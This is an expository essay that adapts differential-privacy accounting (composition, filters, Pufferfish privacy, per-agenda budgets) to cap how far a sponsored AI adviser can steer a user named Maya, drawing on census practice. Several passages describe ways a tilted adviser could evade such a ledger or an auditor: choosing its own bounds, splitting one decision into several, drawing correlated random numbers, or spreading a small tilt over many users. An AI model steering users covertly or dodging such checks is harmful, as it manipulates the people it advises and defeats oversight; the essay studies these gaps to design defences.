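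An operator might want a filter that recalculates the exact total, about 8.5 for the year, before each answer. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a filter can fail when answers are chosen adaptively, even if every answer has a plain epsilon limit with δ at zero. Two ways of continuing a conversation may both fit the budget but do different kinds of harm, one by making rare outcomes more likely and the other by shifting common ones. An adviser that picks between them after seeing how the conversation has gone can do more harm than either would alone. The filter is safe for every budget only if any two possible totals can be ranked, with one worse than the other in every respect. When it fails, epsilon and delta overshoot by at most a factor that grows very slowly with the number of answers. For an influence budget, the simple Rényi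 sum is probably the better choice because it avoids this problem, though it raises the year's total from about 8.5 to 9.8.

### A ledger for an adviser

These papers don't discuss advice, but their results support the following procedure for each question.

1. Before the AI drafts anything, the ledger software sets an upper bound on the epsilon of the method that will produce the answer.
2. The software adds this bound to the amount already used and compares the sum with the budget.
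3. If the sum fits, the AI answers. If it doesn't, the software softens the answer by choosing a method with a lower bound, or hands the question to the reference adviser or a person.
4. The software records the bound, and only then sends the answer.

Feldman and Zrnic note that the exact divergence is sometimes impossible to compute, but that an upper bound is enough to keep the guarantee. They also note that an analyst whose next step would exceed the remaining budget can change the step and check it against the filter again, which is what makes softening the advice legitimate.

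The bound may depend on anything already said, but not on the answer it applies to. Suppose the software drafted the answer first, charged more if it named the sponsor's product, and withheld it if the charge exceeded the remaining budget. The tilted and even-handed advisers would then withhold answers at different rates, and the ledger would not include that difference. For the same reason, the rule that sets the bounds must not depend on the agenda. An AI that chose its own bounds could use much of the budget on trivial questions to suit its sponsor, and the ledger would not include the influence of that choice. The ledger software therefore has to be separate from the adviser.

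Suppose Maya has a budget of 0.25 for one week. With so few answers, basic composition gives the tighter total, so the software adds up the influence of each answer.

| Question | Bound proposed | Left before | Action | Recorded | Left after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which kettle? | 0.05 | 0.25 | Answer | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Which energy tariff? | 0.05 | 0.20 | Answer | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Repair or replace the boiler? | 0.10 | 0.15 | Answer | 0.10 | 0.05 |
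| Which heating insurance? | 0.10 | 0.05 | Soften | 0.05 | 0 |
| Which thermostat? | 0.05 | 0 | Pass on the reference adviser's answer | 0 | 0 |

Softening here means mixing less of the AI's own choice into the reference adviser's answers. A limit of 0.10 lets the AI use its own choice about 9.5% of the time, and a limit of 0.05 about 4.9%. After the five answers, nothing Maya does that week can be more than e^0.25 (about 1.28) times as likely as it would have been with the reference adviser alone.

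The software records the full bound even when the AI gives an answer that the reference adviser was just as likely to give. But if Maya asks what the AI told her on Tuesday, quoting the old answer word for word is post-processing and adds nothing to the total. Rewriting the answer or bringing it up unprompted is a new choice, so it needs a new entry.

Over a year the software should keep two sums, the plain sum of the limits and the sum of their squares, and halt when either reaches its cap. Large answers count for more in the sum of squares. An answer with a limit of 0.2 adds as much to the plain sum as four ordinary answers, but as much to the sum of squares as fifteen.

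Like a KL budget, a cap on the total allows one very slanted answer. Whitehouse and colleagues consider it an advantage that an analyst who needs only one more result can use all of the remaining budget on it. An adviser that had used none of the advanced budget of 9.8 could give a single answer with a limit of 1.62, so the ledger also needs a per-answer limit.

An operator who fixes in advance how many steps will draw on the budget doesn't need adaptive accounting. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026) surveys AI agents that serve one person and keep a memory of them. One method it reviews, DP-ES, improves an agent's instructions over T rounds. Each round scores K candidate versions on private records and adds noise to the scores, so the agent's designers know there will be at most T × K noisy scores. An operator could likewise let the AI depart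 from the reference adviser on 200 answers a year, chosen by a rule that ignores the agenda, and otherwise pass on the reference's own answers. If each of those 200 answers added 0.0513 to the running total, the year's total would be 10.3 under basic composition and 4.1 under advanced composition.

The total covers only the counted steps. Lin and colleagues derive a joint limit for a bounded amount of instruction-rewriting and memory-reading, and find that it fails once the agent acts on the raw memory. Similarly, an adviser that also books appointments or fills shopping baskets could influence Maya through those actions without adding to the total, so each one needs to be counted too.

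### Conversations, users and resets

Someone also has to decide what the budget covers, as designers of privacy systems do. Kifer and colleagues distinguish user-level privacy, which hides everything one person contributed, from action-level privacy, which hides a single click or share. When Facebook released data on shared web links, it protected single actions. Most people had taken few actions, so it could set the limit low enough to give 99% of users something close to user-level protection. Kifer and colleagues call this a principled compromise, but say an organisation shouldn't stop there.

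For advice, a budget per conversation has the same weakness. If Maya's 1,000 answers come in 250 conversations of four, each conversation totals only about 0.21, and a vendor could truthfully say that no conversation makes any decision more than 1.23 times as likely. Her basic total for the year is still 51.3. A budget for each decision would be more informative. Lin and colleagues point out that if one private fact appears in k records, the limit for the fact is k times the limit for a record. Similarly, if Maya asks eight questions about her boiler over a month, the limit on the final decision is about 0.41, so a choice could become up to 1.5 times as likely. But someone would have to say which answers bear on which decision, and if the AI did this itself, it could split one decision into several, each with its own budget.

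A lifetime budget for each user gives the clearest guarantee but is the hardest to sustain, because it must eventually run out. The usual compromise is a budget per user per period, and its protection depends on how often it resets. In 2017, Jun Tang and colleagues examined Apple's system for collecting usage data from Mac computers with differential privacy. Each item sent had an epsilon of 1 or 2, but the system allowed a total of up to 16 per day. By basic composition, the total epsilon could reach 480 over 30 days.

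Privacy engineers have a better justification for fresh budgets than advisers do. *Privacy Budget Scheduling* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2021) describes PrivateKube, an extension to Kubernetes, the software that many companies use to run programs across their machines. PrivateKube treats the privacy budget as a resource like memory or processor time, except that a program can't return budget when it finishes. It divides incoming data into blocks, such as one per day, gives each block its own budget and retires the block when its budget is used up. A new day's records get a new budget because no earlier model has used them. Maya, by contrast, is the same person in June as in May, and her opinions in June include any changes the adviser made in May.

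So the limits for successive periods have to be added, just like those for successive answers. A budget that resets every 1 January also lets the adviser use two years' allowance within a few weeks, some in December and the rest in January. A cap on any 365 consecutive days prevents this. An operator could use a filter to enforce the 365-day cap and an odometer that never resets to show Maya what ten years of compliant advice add up to.

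### Who keeps the ledger

Usually only the vendor can calculate the bounds, because the calculation needs the model's probabilities. The vendor also benefits from a low total. Luo and colleagues could assume that programs would use no more of the budget than they declared. They worried that programmers would ask for too much, because a larger budget makes a model more accurate. A vendor with a sponsor is instead tempted to declare too little.

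The vendor can't alter a ledger kept on the user's own device. Feldman and Zrnic describe this arrangement for data collection, where each user runs a filter locally and stops responding once the filter shows that the budget is exhausted. Maya's phone could add up the declared limits in the same way and switch to a reference adviser when the budget runs out. The phone would detect if the vendor left answers out of its count, but it couldn't tell whether an answer declared at 0.0513 stayed within that limit.

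An employer can require its suppliers to keep proper records and can include every tool its staff use in the running total. But an employer that writes the assistant's instructions has an agenda too, and its staff may not want it to read their questions. An outside auditor has less of a stake but would still have to see some conversations to check the limits.

Splitting the job among three parties might address these weaknesses. The vendor would attach a signed limit to every answer, Maya's phone would add up the limits, and an auditor would compare a random sample of answers with the model's probabilities, seeing only the sampled conversations. The vendor would still have to prove that its declared limits hold, since sampling can miss a rare slant.

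### Several accounts and several vendors

If Maya uses three assistants, each with a yearly budget of 5, her total is 5 or 15 depending on whose influence we are counting. If one sponsor pays all three, switching its interest on or off changes the answers of all three assistants, and the basic total is 15. If the sponsors are unrelated, switching one of them changes only one assistant, so that sponsor's influence stays within 5. This holds even if Maya pastes one assistant's answers into another, because the second assistant treats the same text the same way whichever agenda produced it. But if all three sponsors sell new boilers, the influence of their shared interest in persuading her to replace hers can again reach 15.

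Maya could have the three conversations at the same time, switching between windows, without adding to the total. Regehr and colleagues explain that earlier work showed that, by all the common measures of privacy loss, interleaving conversations causes no more loss than having them one after another. Someone could therefore collect the three records at the end of the year and add them in any order.

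Enforcing a joint cap during the year is harder. If 0.05 is left and two assistants check the balance at the same moment, each finds enough for an answer, and together they use 0.10. PrivateKube avoids this by tracking the budget allocated to a program separately from the budget the program has consumed, and counting both as unavailable. Assistants from competing companies would need a shared ledger that does the same, presumably on the user's device. Without one, the only safe option is to divide the cap in advance, giving each of the three assistants a third. That wastes whatever an assistant doesn't use, which could be most of its share if Maya rarely opens it.

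Two accounts with one vendor cause the same problem. A person with a work account and a private one gets two full budgets unless someone links the accounts. The vendor could link them, but many people keep them separate to prevent that. A ledger on the device can cover both accounts without revealing to the vendor that they belong to the same person.

### When the budget is gone

Refusing to answer also influences the user. If the adviser stops answering right after Maya reads the case for replacing her boiler, she may decide without seeing the case against it.

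The filter theorems compare two conversations that run under the same filter, and both produce blanks after the filter halts. The decision to halt depends only on the record, so a tilted and an even-handed adviser with the same history stop answering at the same point, and stopping adds nothing to the privacy loss. This result doesn't hold when the reference adviser has no ledger and would have gone on answering. If the filtered adviser is certain to refuse at that point, the ratio between the two advisers' probabilities is infinite.

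Passing on the reference adviser's own answers avoids the problem, because the ratio is then exactly 1 and the conversation can continue indefinitely without using any more of the budget. Maya loses the AI's extra skill, which may be serious on a difficult question, but she still gets an answer from a source that somebody has judged trustworthy. Handing the question to a person can also work, provided the AI neither chooses the person nor writes the summary that person reads. Otherwise, the AI can keep steering Maya after its budget has run out.

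Other people can also use up a budget on purpose. A competitor's app might send hundreds of automated questions through Maya's account, or a colleague might exhaust a shared departmental budget. If the system falls back to the reference adviser, the attacker can make the advice worse but can't slant it. Some vendors might want budgets to run out. A vendor that sells larger budgets can present a refill as more help, although it also lets the sponsor influence the user more. The user decides whether to buy the refill after months of the influence that the budget was meant to limit.

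Luo and colleagues release each block's budget in stages, so that early requests can't take what later ones will need, and give priority to whoever has asked for the smallest share. They prove that under these rules nobody gains by misstating what they need. In their tests, the method let more programs run than simpler rules did, with a small added delay. If 1/52 of Maya's yearly basic budget of 51.3 were released each week, she could get about 19 answers a week at the full limit, and anything unused would carry forward. An institution could give each member of staff a guaranteed share in the same way.

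Their rule of granting a request in full or making it wait suits advice less well. They use it because a model trained with too little budget may be inaccurate in ways that are hard to predict. But someone whose boiler has failed in January can't wait for next week's allowance, and a softened answer is better for her than a delayed one. The operator could also reserve part of each year's budget for urgent questions, though the ledger software, not the AI, would have to decide which questions are urgent.

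## Cases where the per-answer limits do not add up

The ledger adds up limits on the ratio between two advisers' probabilities of giving an answer, and each limit has to hold after every possible earlier conversation. The composition theorems don't cover quantities an operator might prefer to record because they are easier to observe, such as how much each answer changes users' decisions, and these may not add up.

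Suppose a researcher runs a trial with people whose boilers have failed, half of whom would replace the boiler without advice. One group reads that repairs currently take eight weeks, and another reads that the coming month will be unusually cold. Half of each group replace the boiler. A third group reads both answers, and 90% replace it. Measured separately, each answer has an epsilon of 0, but the pair has an epsilon of 1.61. To get numbers that add up, the researcher would have to test the second answer on people who had already read the first. With ten answers that users might see in any combination, that could take 1,024 groups. Comparing each answer separately with no advice can miss these combined effects whenever several answers bear on one decision.

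### A program that reveals nothing the first time

Privacy researchers met the same problem when protecting people whose records are related. In a dataset about an infectious disease, deleting one patient's record leaves the records of the relatives she infected, which give strong clues about her. Only an empty dataset would remove every clue, and a publication close to what an empty dataset would produce is useless. Pufferfish privacy therefore limits what an outsider can learn. The data holder lists the secrets to protect and the beliefs about the data that an outsider might start with. The publication may then change the outsider's odds on any secret by a factor of at most e^ε.

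*Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that a program can meet this limit perfectly when it runs once and reveal the whole dataset when it runs again. One of its examples works with as few as three people. Suppose Ada and two strangers, Clara and Dev, each answer yes or no to a survey, and an outsider regards every answer as a fair coin toss. On each run, the program picks one of two facts at random and publishes it. The first is whether Clara's answer matches Ada's and whether Dev's does. The second is whether the number of yes answers is odd or even. Ada and Clara answered yes, and Dev answered no.

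| What the outsider has read | Answers that fit (Ada, Clara, Dev) | Chance that Ada said yes |
|---|---|---|
| Clara matches Ada, Dev does not | yes-yes-no, no-no-yes | 1/2 |
| The number of yes answers is even | yes-yes-no, yes-no-yes, no-yes-yes, no-no-no | 1/2 |
| Both statements | yes-yes-no | 1 |

Either statement alone leaves the outsider's odds on all three people unchanged, so one run has a Pufferfish epsilon of zero. The two together reveal every answer. Because the program sometimes repeats a statement, the outsider needs three runs on average to see both. After ten runs, the chance that the answers are still secret is 1 in 512.

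Protecting more secrets doesn't help, since the example already protects all three answers. Allowing for a range of beliefs close to the truth doesn't help either. Bai and colleagues describe another program that has a finite limit under such a range but still reveals its secret after three runs on average. If the data holder allows for every possible belief, Pufferfish becomes differential privacy and the limits add up, but the publications become less useful because they must also account for beliefs that nobody holds.

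Differential privacy would have ruled out the three-person program from the start. If Ada's answer changes from yes to no while Clara's and Dev's stay fixed, the statement that Clara matches Ada goes from true to false, so the ratio of the probabilities of publishing it is infinite. Pufferfish allows the program because it averages over what Clara and Dev might have said, but the next publication can remove that uncertainty.

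Bai and colleagues then prove that a Pufferfish program's limits add up only if the program meets a condition on every dataset in which a secret is true. The logarithm of an output's probability on that dataset must be at most ε above a weighted average of the same logarithm over datasets in which the secret is false. They also prove that such conditions survive post-processing only if each average puts all its weight on a single dataset, which makes the condition the ordinary inequality of differential privacy. An influence budget needs limits that both add up and survive post-processing, because the ledger adds the limits and the user's mind processes the answers. The proof covers limits without a delta, and they conjecture that similar results hold for limits with one and for Rényi divergence.

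*Differential privacy from axioms* (2025) reaches a related conclusion. It sets four requirements for a reasonable measure of privacy, one of which is that the total must grow more slowly than the number of publications, and shows that any measure meeting all four implies differential privacy. Bai and colleagues point out that the result doesn't cover related records, and that even a pure epsilon limit fails the growth requirement. Still, an operator who invents a new measure of influence and wants it to add up will probably end up with something close to a limit on ratios.

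### A coin tossed once a year

Some secrets are inferred from a dataset rather than recorded in it. *Differential Confounding Privacy and Inverse Composition* (Zhang, Malin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a driver's accident risk, which an insurer infers from data that the car collects. Drivers with the same risk can produce many different datasets. The paper defines differential confounding privacy, which limits how much more likely any output is under one value of the secret than under another, averaging over the datasets that go with each value.

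They find that the total privacy loss of several publications is the sum of the separate losses plus an extra term. The term appears even if each publication adds independent noise, because they all draw on the same dataset. It is zero if the secret completely determines the dataset, as in differential privacy. Otherwise, the sum of the separate losses is not generally a valid limit on the total. *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* shows how to approximate the optimal total, but that also understates the true loss in this case. The three-person program is an example, because Ada's answer is the secret and does not completely determine the other two answers.

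The theorem's claim that the optimal total is too low whenever the extra term is not zero seems too strong. If two publications print the same noisy measurement, the second reveals nothing new, so counting it as a fresh publication makes the total too high. Because the total can also be too low, it is still unsafe as a cap.

An ordinary programming decision could cause the same failure in an adviser. The tilted adviser in the running example passes on the reference adviser's answer with probability 0.95 and otherwise names the sponsor's product, and its software draws a new random number for each answer. Suppose the software instead draws one number per user per year. One user in twenty gets the sponsor's product in every answer that year, and the rest get even-handed advice. Across all users, any single answer still names the sponsor's product 52.5% of the time, so its epsilon still appears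 to be 0.0513 and the basic total for the year's 1,000 answers appears to be 51.3. But the probability that all 1,000 answers name the sponsor's product is now about 0.05, against 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ with the even-handed adviser. The natural logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is about 690, far above 51.3.

The ledger's rule would prevent this if the operator applied it properly, because the limit has to hold after every history. Once a user has heard the sponsor's name ten times in a row, she is very probably one of the steered users. The adviser will then name the rival next with a probability of 0.009, and the epsilon for that one answer is about 4.0. An auditor who asks each test account a single question would never find this. Anything that persists from one answer to the next can have the same effect as the yearly random number, including a profile the assistant keeps of the user or an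 instruction the operator sends to only some accounts.

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound of the same form on the information that a series of AI answers can leak. The bound is the sum of the per-answer limits plus a term for the dependence between the answers.

### When users compare notes

A ledger that adds up correctly for one user can still understate the agenda's effect on her, because the agenda may also reach her by a second route. In the survey of Ada and her son Byron, Tschantz and colleagues imagine a scientist who tosses a coin to decide whether to give Byron the disease. This changes only Byron's entry, since a son's condition doesn't affect his mother's genes. If the scientist could change Ada's genetic status instead, both entries might change, and epsilon for the published list could double.

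An agenda is like Ada's genes, and the assistant's answers are like the entries. Suppose Maya and four colleagues at a clinic each ask the same assistant which of two equally good booking systems to buy. The assistant has the running example's tilt, so each person's ledger records 0.0513. Maya then asks the others what they heard and goes with the majority. Switching on the agenda affects all five answers and raises her chance of choosing the sponsor's system from 50% to 54.7%. If she had relied on her own answer alone, it would have risen to 52.5%. Her chance of choosing the rival's system falls from 50% to 45.3%, which is an epsilon of about 0.10, nearly twice what her ledger shows. The true limit is five times 0.0513, or about 0.26, which would allow her chance of choosing the sponsor's system to reach 61%.

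Maya's ledger accurately records what the assistant told her but omits what it told her colleagues. A budget meant to cap the agenda's effect on her would have to count the answers they received too.

Counting everyone in full soon makes the limit useless. If the clinic has 200 staff and all of them ask, the limit for a single question is about 10.3. For privacy, Bai and colleagues instead count in full only the b entries most closely tied to a secret, then add one allowance, a, for whatever the remaining entries reveal. The total is bε + a, and the data holder can choose the b that makes it smallest. Bai and colleagues call the list of possible (b, a) pairs an influence curve.

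Suppose a diary records whether someone is ill each day, and each day's state matches the previous day's with probability 0.7. A publication based on the diary has a limit of 0.1 for any single day, and the diarist wants to hide whether she was ill on a particular Wednesday. A limit of 0.1 is too low for this, because the neighbouring days give clues about Wednesday. Adding the limits for all 365 days gives 36.5, which is much higher than necessary. By the formula in the paper, the days outside the window from Monday to Friday contribute at most about 0.26, so the total is 5 × 0.1 + 0.26, or about 0.76. A second publication from the same diary adds only 0.5, because the 0.26 is counted once.

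For the clinic, an accountant could count Maya and her four close colleagues in full and add an allowance for office gossip. A one-time allowance works only if every publication uses the same diary, but the assistant gives the staff new answers every week, so the allowance would keep growing. Someone would also have to estimate who talks to whom. If the rest of the office mattered more than the accountant assumed, the calculated limit would be too low, although Bai and colleagues show that in their setting the error is at most the amount by which the allowance fell short.

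### One agenda and a million users

A shared agenda can have a large effect even if the users never communicate with each other. Suppose each of a million people asks an assistant one question, and the assistant has the running example's tilt. An even-handed adviser would name the sponsor's product about 500,000 times, with a standard deviation of 500. The tilted adviser names it about 525,000 times. If people buy what it names, the sponsor gains 25,000 sales, or 50 standard deviations. Yet the entry in each person's ledger is only 0.0513, too small for anyone to detect the tilt from their own answer.

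The effect can also reach people who never use the assistant. If a million people would vote 520,000 to 480,000 in favour of a referendum measure, and a slanted assistant turns 25,000 supporters into opponents, the measure fails by 10,000 votes. On average, each voter's chance of voting yes falls from 52% to 49.5%, which is within a limit of 0.0513. But the measure's chance of passing falls from nearly 100% to nearly zero, and the result binds everyone.

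Per-person budgets don't limit an agenda's total influence across many people. Each budget compares one person's conversation with the agenda switched on and with it switched off. But the agenda is a single input to a million conversations, so switching it changes all of them together. For the million answers as a set, basic composition gives a total of about 51,300 and advanced composition gives about 1,585, even though each person's share is small.

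Differential privacy deliberately allows the equivalent effect in a survey. If a million people use the randomised-response machine, each with an epsilon of 1.10, researchers can still estimate the share with the disease to within about 0.2 percentage points. In advice, all the answers share the sponsor's agenda. Giving each user a separate budget therefore protects individuals, as differential privacy protects Ada, but lets the sponsor influence the population as a whole, just as researchers can learn how common the disease is.

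### A budget for the agenda

A budget per agenda would compare all answers to all users with the agenda on and off. The table shows what different caps would mean for a million people who each ask one question, using a delta of one in a million for the advanced total.

| Cap | Limit per answer | Most choices moved, on average | Compared with chance scatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0513 for each person, no joint cap | 0.0513 | 25,000 | 50 times |
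| Advanced total of 9.8 for everyone together | 0.0016 | About 810 | 1.6 times |
| Basic total of 51.3 for everyone together | 0.00005 | About 26 | One-twentieth |

The advanced cap keeps the agenda hard to detect even in the complete record, and the basic cap almost eliminates the agenda's effect on choices. Both need a per-answer limit far smaller than any that would be reasonable for one user. Doubling the number of users halves the limit under the basic cap and divides it by about 1.4 under the advanced cap. A vendor could instead keep the limit at 0.0513 and let the assistant depart from the reference adviser for only 1,000 of the million people.

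Someone also has to keep a single count across all users. A ledger on Maya's phone can't do this, because the phone has no record of what other people were told. Keeping the count doesn't require reading anyone's conversations. A vendor that applies the same limit to every answer needs only the number of answers, and phones could report their yearly totals without including the questions. If several vendors carry the same sponsor's agenda, their counts belong in one ledger, for the same reason that the counts from one user's several assistants do.

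Deciding which agenda an answer counts against is harder, because the software can calculate how far an answer's probability departs from the reference adviser's, but not whether a sponsor, a trained opinion or better judgement caused the departure. If nobody can separate these causes, the cautious course is to count every departure against every agenda that might have produced it. That could use up the budget on advice that only improved on the reference. An operator that can switch off a sponsor's instruction can measure that agenda separately, which is a good reason to put sponsorship in a written instruction rather than in the training data.

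The software must also draw its random numbers separately for each user. Suppose it drew one number a day and, on one day in twenty, named the sponsor's product to everyone. If a million people each asked one question a day, the average gain would still be 25,000 sales a day, but the sponsor would make 500,000 extra sales on one day in twenty and none on the others. The sum of the limits, 51,300, would no longer hold, because all million answers each day would depend on the same number.

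A shared agenda is easier to detect than a personal one because it leaves evidence in everyone's answers. An auditor who samples one answer from each of 10,000 users would expect about 250 extra recommendations for the sponsor, five times the chance scatter of 50. To measure this excess, the auditor needs to know what an even-handed adviser would have told the same people. A sponsor could make the tilt harder to detect by leaning less and reaching more users. With a tilt a tenth as large, spread over ten million people, the sponsor would still gain 25,000 sales, but the sample would contain only about 25 extra recommendations, half the chance scatter. The auditor would need about a million answers to detect the tilt as clearly as before.

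## Choosing the total and paying for it in usefulness

The running example started from a per-answer limit of 0.0513, and the year's totals of 9.8 and 51.3 followed from it. A real operator or regulator would instead have to choose a total and then divide it among the answers. That requires knowing what each total would allow the AI to do and how much good advice it would rule out.

### What a total permits

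Maya might take out a loan, stop taking a medicine or change how she votes. Let p be the probability of one such event if she gets her advice from the reference adviser. Under a total of ε and δ, the AI can raise that probability to at most

e^ε × p + δ.

Applying the same rule to the event *not* happening gives a second limit, which is 1 − (1 − p)/e^ε if we ignore δ. This limit is lower than the first when the event is already fairly common. The table uses whichever limit is lower, with δ set to one in a million.

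| Probability with the reference adviser | Total of 0.1 | Total of 1 | Total of 3 | Total of 9.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.1% | 27.2% | 95.5% | No useful limit |
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 20.1% | No useful limit |
| 0.01% | 0.011% | 0.027% | 0.20% | No useful limit |

A total of 1 allows an event's probability to rise from 1% to 2.7%. Maya might accept that for a small loan but not for stopping a heart medicine. A total of 9.8 allows probabilities to rise by a factor of nearly 19,000, so it protects her only against events that would otherwise be rarer than about one in 19,000. Even a one-in-a-million event could reach a probability of 1.9%.

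The last column makes the running example look worse than it is, because many pairs of epsilon and delta describe the same year. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* compares relying on one pair to studying an elephant by a single hair on its tail. The Rényi inequality, with the best order for each event, gives lower ceilings of 87% for the 10% event, 37% for the 1% event and 2.8% for the 0.01% event. These ceilings are still loose, since they allow the rarest event to become 280 times as likely.

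Kifer and colleagues suggest estimating the probability p of the event one wants to prevent, then checking whether a risk of e^ε × p would be manageable. Suppose one pension saver in 1,000 puts all her savings into a single risky fund during a year of advice from the reference adviser, and a regulator would tolerate two in 1,000. The total ε is then ln 2, or about 0.69. By Steinke's formula, each of 1,000 answers could use about 0.0041, less than a tenth of the running example's limit.

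Similarly, *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (Pathiraja and Reiter, 2026) converts a limit on a snooper's odds of learning something sensitive into a value of epsilon. *Prior-itizing Privacy* (2023) also starts from the risk an agency will accept. Its calculations don't involve the confidential data, so choosing epsilon uses none of the privacy budget. An influence budget needs the same property, because if someone set Maya's total after reading what the AI had told her, the AI's answers could affect the total.

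The hard part is estimating p. Kifer and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to foresee every harmful event or estimate its probability. *Differential Privacy: An Economic Method for Choosing Epsilon* (Hsu and colleagues, 2014) instead uses the average cost of whatever might go wrong, which can rise by a factor of at most e^ε. Suppose poor decisions cost Maya £400 a year on average with the reference adviser. With a total of 0.69, the AI could at most double this to £800, apart from a tiny allowance for δ. The limit also applies to reductions, so the AI could at best halve the cost to £200, which means Maya risks losing £400 a year for a chance to save £200.

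### What a tight total costs

Suppose a question has one clearly better answer, and the reference adviser gives it 20% of the time. With a per-answer limit of 0.0513, the AI can give that answer at most 0.2 × 1.0526, or about 21% of the time, even if it is certain the answer is right. Larger improvements use much more of the budget.

| How often the AI gives the better answer | Epsilon for one answer | Such answers allowed by a basic total of 51.3 |
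|---|---|---|
| 21% | 0.05 | 1,000 |
| 30% | 0.41 | 126 |
| 50% | 0.92 | 55 |
| 90% | 2.08 | 24 |
| 99% | 4.38 | 11 |

Inverting the conversion from trials to epsilon shows that, under a limit of ε, the AI can raise the probability of the better answer by at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). At ε = 0.0513, that is 2.6 percentage points, however good the AI is, so over 1,000 questions it can give at most about 26 more good answers than the reference adviser. The ceiling on extra recommendations for the sponsor was also about 26. The limit applies to any departure from the reference, so it allows about as much improvement as steering.

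Totals low enough to protect Maya leave almost no room for improvement. With δ at one in a million, a yearly total of 1 allows 0.0059 per answer, or at most three more good answers in 1,000 than the reference adviser would give. A total of 3 allows about nine. An AI held to a total of 1 for everything it tells her would be practically indistinguishable from the reference adviser, so the operator might as well use the reference adviser alone.

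A tight limit can reduce accuracy more when the reference adviser is weaker. If the adviser is right 95% of the time, a perfect AI could add only five percentage points, so the limit can't lose more than that. If it is right 20% of the time, the limit could lose nearly 80 points. (The influence limiter also discards useful information, but mostly while an adviser is still building its record.) Using the whole budget on one question can help. With a total of 1, the AI could give the better answer to that question 54% of the time instead of 20%, but it would have to repeat the reference adviser's answers for the rest of the year.

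### Loosening the limit

An operator could give each subject its own budget. Suppose Maya asks 100 questions in each of ten subjects, and each subject has a total of 1. The per-answer limit rises from 0.0059 to about 0.019, and the AI can give about nine extra good answers a year instead of three. But her total over all ten subjects is then about 3.3, so the chance of a decision that draws on all of them could rise from 1% to about 27%.

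Kifer and colleagues consider a similar arrangement for research groups that query the same data. Each group gets its own budget, and the guarantee for each holds only if the groups don't share their findings. A contract can forbid sharing, but it couldn't stop Maya from remembering advice about her mortgage when she decides about her boiler. Someone also has to classify the questions, and a question about paying for a boiler could belong under housing, debt or insurance.

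Another option is to limit only the answers to high-stakes questions. With 50 such questions a year sharing a total of 1, each answer can use about 0.026. If the reference adviser gives the better answer to one of them 20% of the time, the AI could give it at most 20.5% of the time. The limit would therefore reduce the AI's usefulness most where good advice matters most. The other 950 answers would have no limit, so the total of 1 would no longer cap the AI's influence on Maya's decisions. For example, an unlimited answer about which newsletter to read could affect how she invests.

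The case for limiting only sponsored subjects is stronger, because a departure from the reference adviser is more suspicious on those subjects. But the operator has to know which subjects matter to the sponsor, including less obvious ones. A boiler maker, for example, benefits from advice about how warm to keep a house. Influence that serves an undeclared agenda would have no limit.

The user loses the least usefulness when the budget limits only the agenda's influence, measured against the same AI without the agenda. If that version gives the better answer 99% of the time, then under a limit of 0.0513 the version with the agenda must still give it at least 98.9% of the time. Improvements over an older adviser don't count against the budget. The user gains nothing from a sponsor's agenda, so the budget could even be zero. A larger one is a concession to the sponsor or an allowance for imperfect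 measurement.

This option has the same weaknesses as the agenda comparison, but it is probably still the best default for ordinary advice where the agenda is an instruction the operator can delete. A tight budget against a reference adviser makes more sense for the few decisions where the user would give up most of the AI's help to avoid being steered.

### How privacy practice chose its numbers

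Privacy researchers and agencies have had to choose epsilon for about twenty years without agreeing on how. Hsu and colleagues noted in 2014 that experiments used values from 0.01 to 7 "with little justification". In 2019, Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan asked practitioners how they had chosen. Some described detailed analysis of possible attacks, while others admitted that their choice was "completely arbitrary". *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (2022) recounts this and describes an early decision at the US Census Bureau, where a group found a value that gave enough accuracy, then tripled it so that researchers could publish more from the same data without asking for a larger budget.

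The draft of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reported a consensus that an epsilon of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. It added that many real systems use values up to 20, that the larger values don't always protect people, and that how to set epsilon was still an open question. When NIST published the final version in March 2025, co-author Gary Howarth said there was "no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness".

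The Census Bureau, for example, raised its total privacy-loss budget while preparing the 2020 census data. It deliberately set a low budget for the first four trial releases. After more than 600 experimental runs, the bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021) announced a larger one, and a press release from the Census Bureau (2021) gave the final figures that June.

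| Stage | Records of people | Housing | Total ε | e^ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial releases, 2019–2020 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 90 |
| Trial release, April 2021 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 | About 200,000 |
| Redistricting data, June 2021 | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 | About 330 million |

The last column, like the 9.8 in the running example, overstates how far the probability of a typical event could move. The final total is still far outside the range that the NIST draft calls conservative.

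An internal committee chose the final total after reviewing comments from people who use the data. The press release lists five kinds of concern, all about accuracy or bias, and the committee raised the budget in response to three of them. It refused requests for nearly perfect accuracy in individual blocks. A committee setting an influence budget should expect similar pressure to raise it from users who want better advice.

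The Census Bureau could measure how much accuracy it lost by protecting privacy. At the April 2021 settings, the noise changed a county's reported population by five people on average, while the 2010 count itself had an uncertainty of about 960 people. An operator could similarly use questions with known answers to test how often an AI gives the better answer under several budgets.

The dispute continued after the Census Bureau chose a number. America First Legal, a conservative law group, sued to stop the bureau from using its 2020 privacy methods in 2030 and to have the 2020 figures revised, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Lawsuits by Trump allies could shape how the 2030 census is done* (2026). The group also challenged how the bureau filled in missing households. Judges dismissed the case in July 2026, and the group appealed to the Supreme Court, according to Straight Arrow's *GOP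 takes fight to overturn Florida's 2020 census to Supreme Court*.

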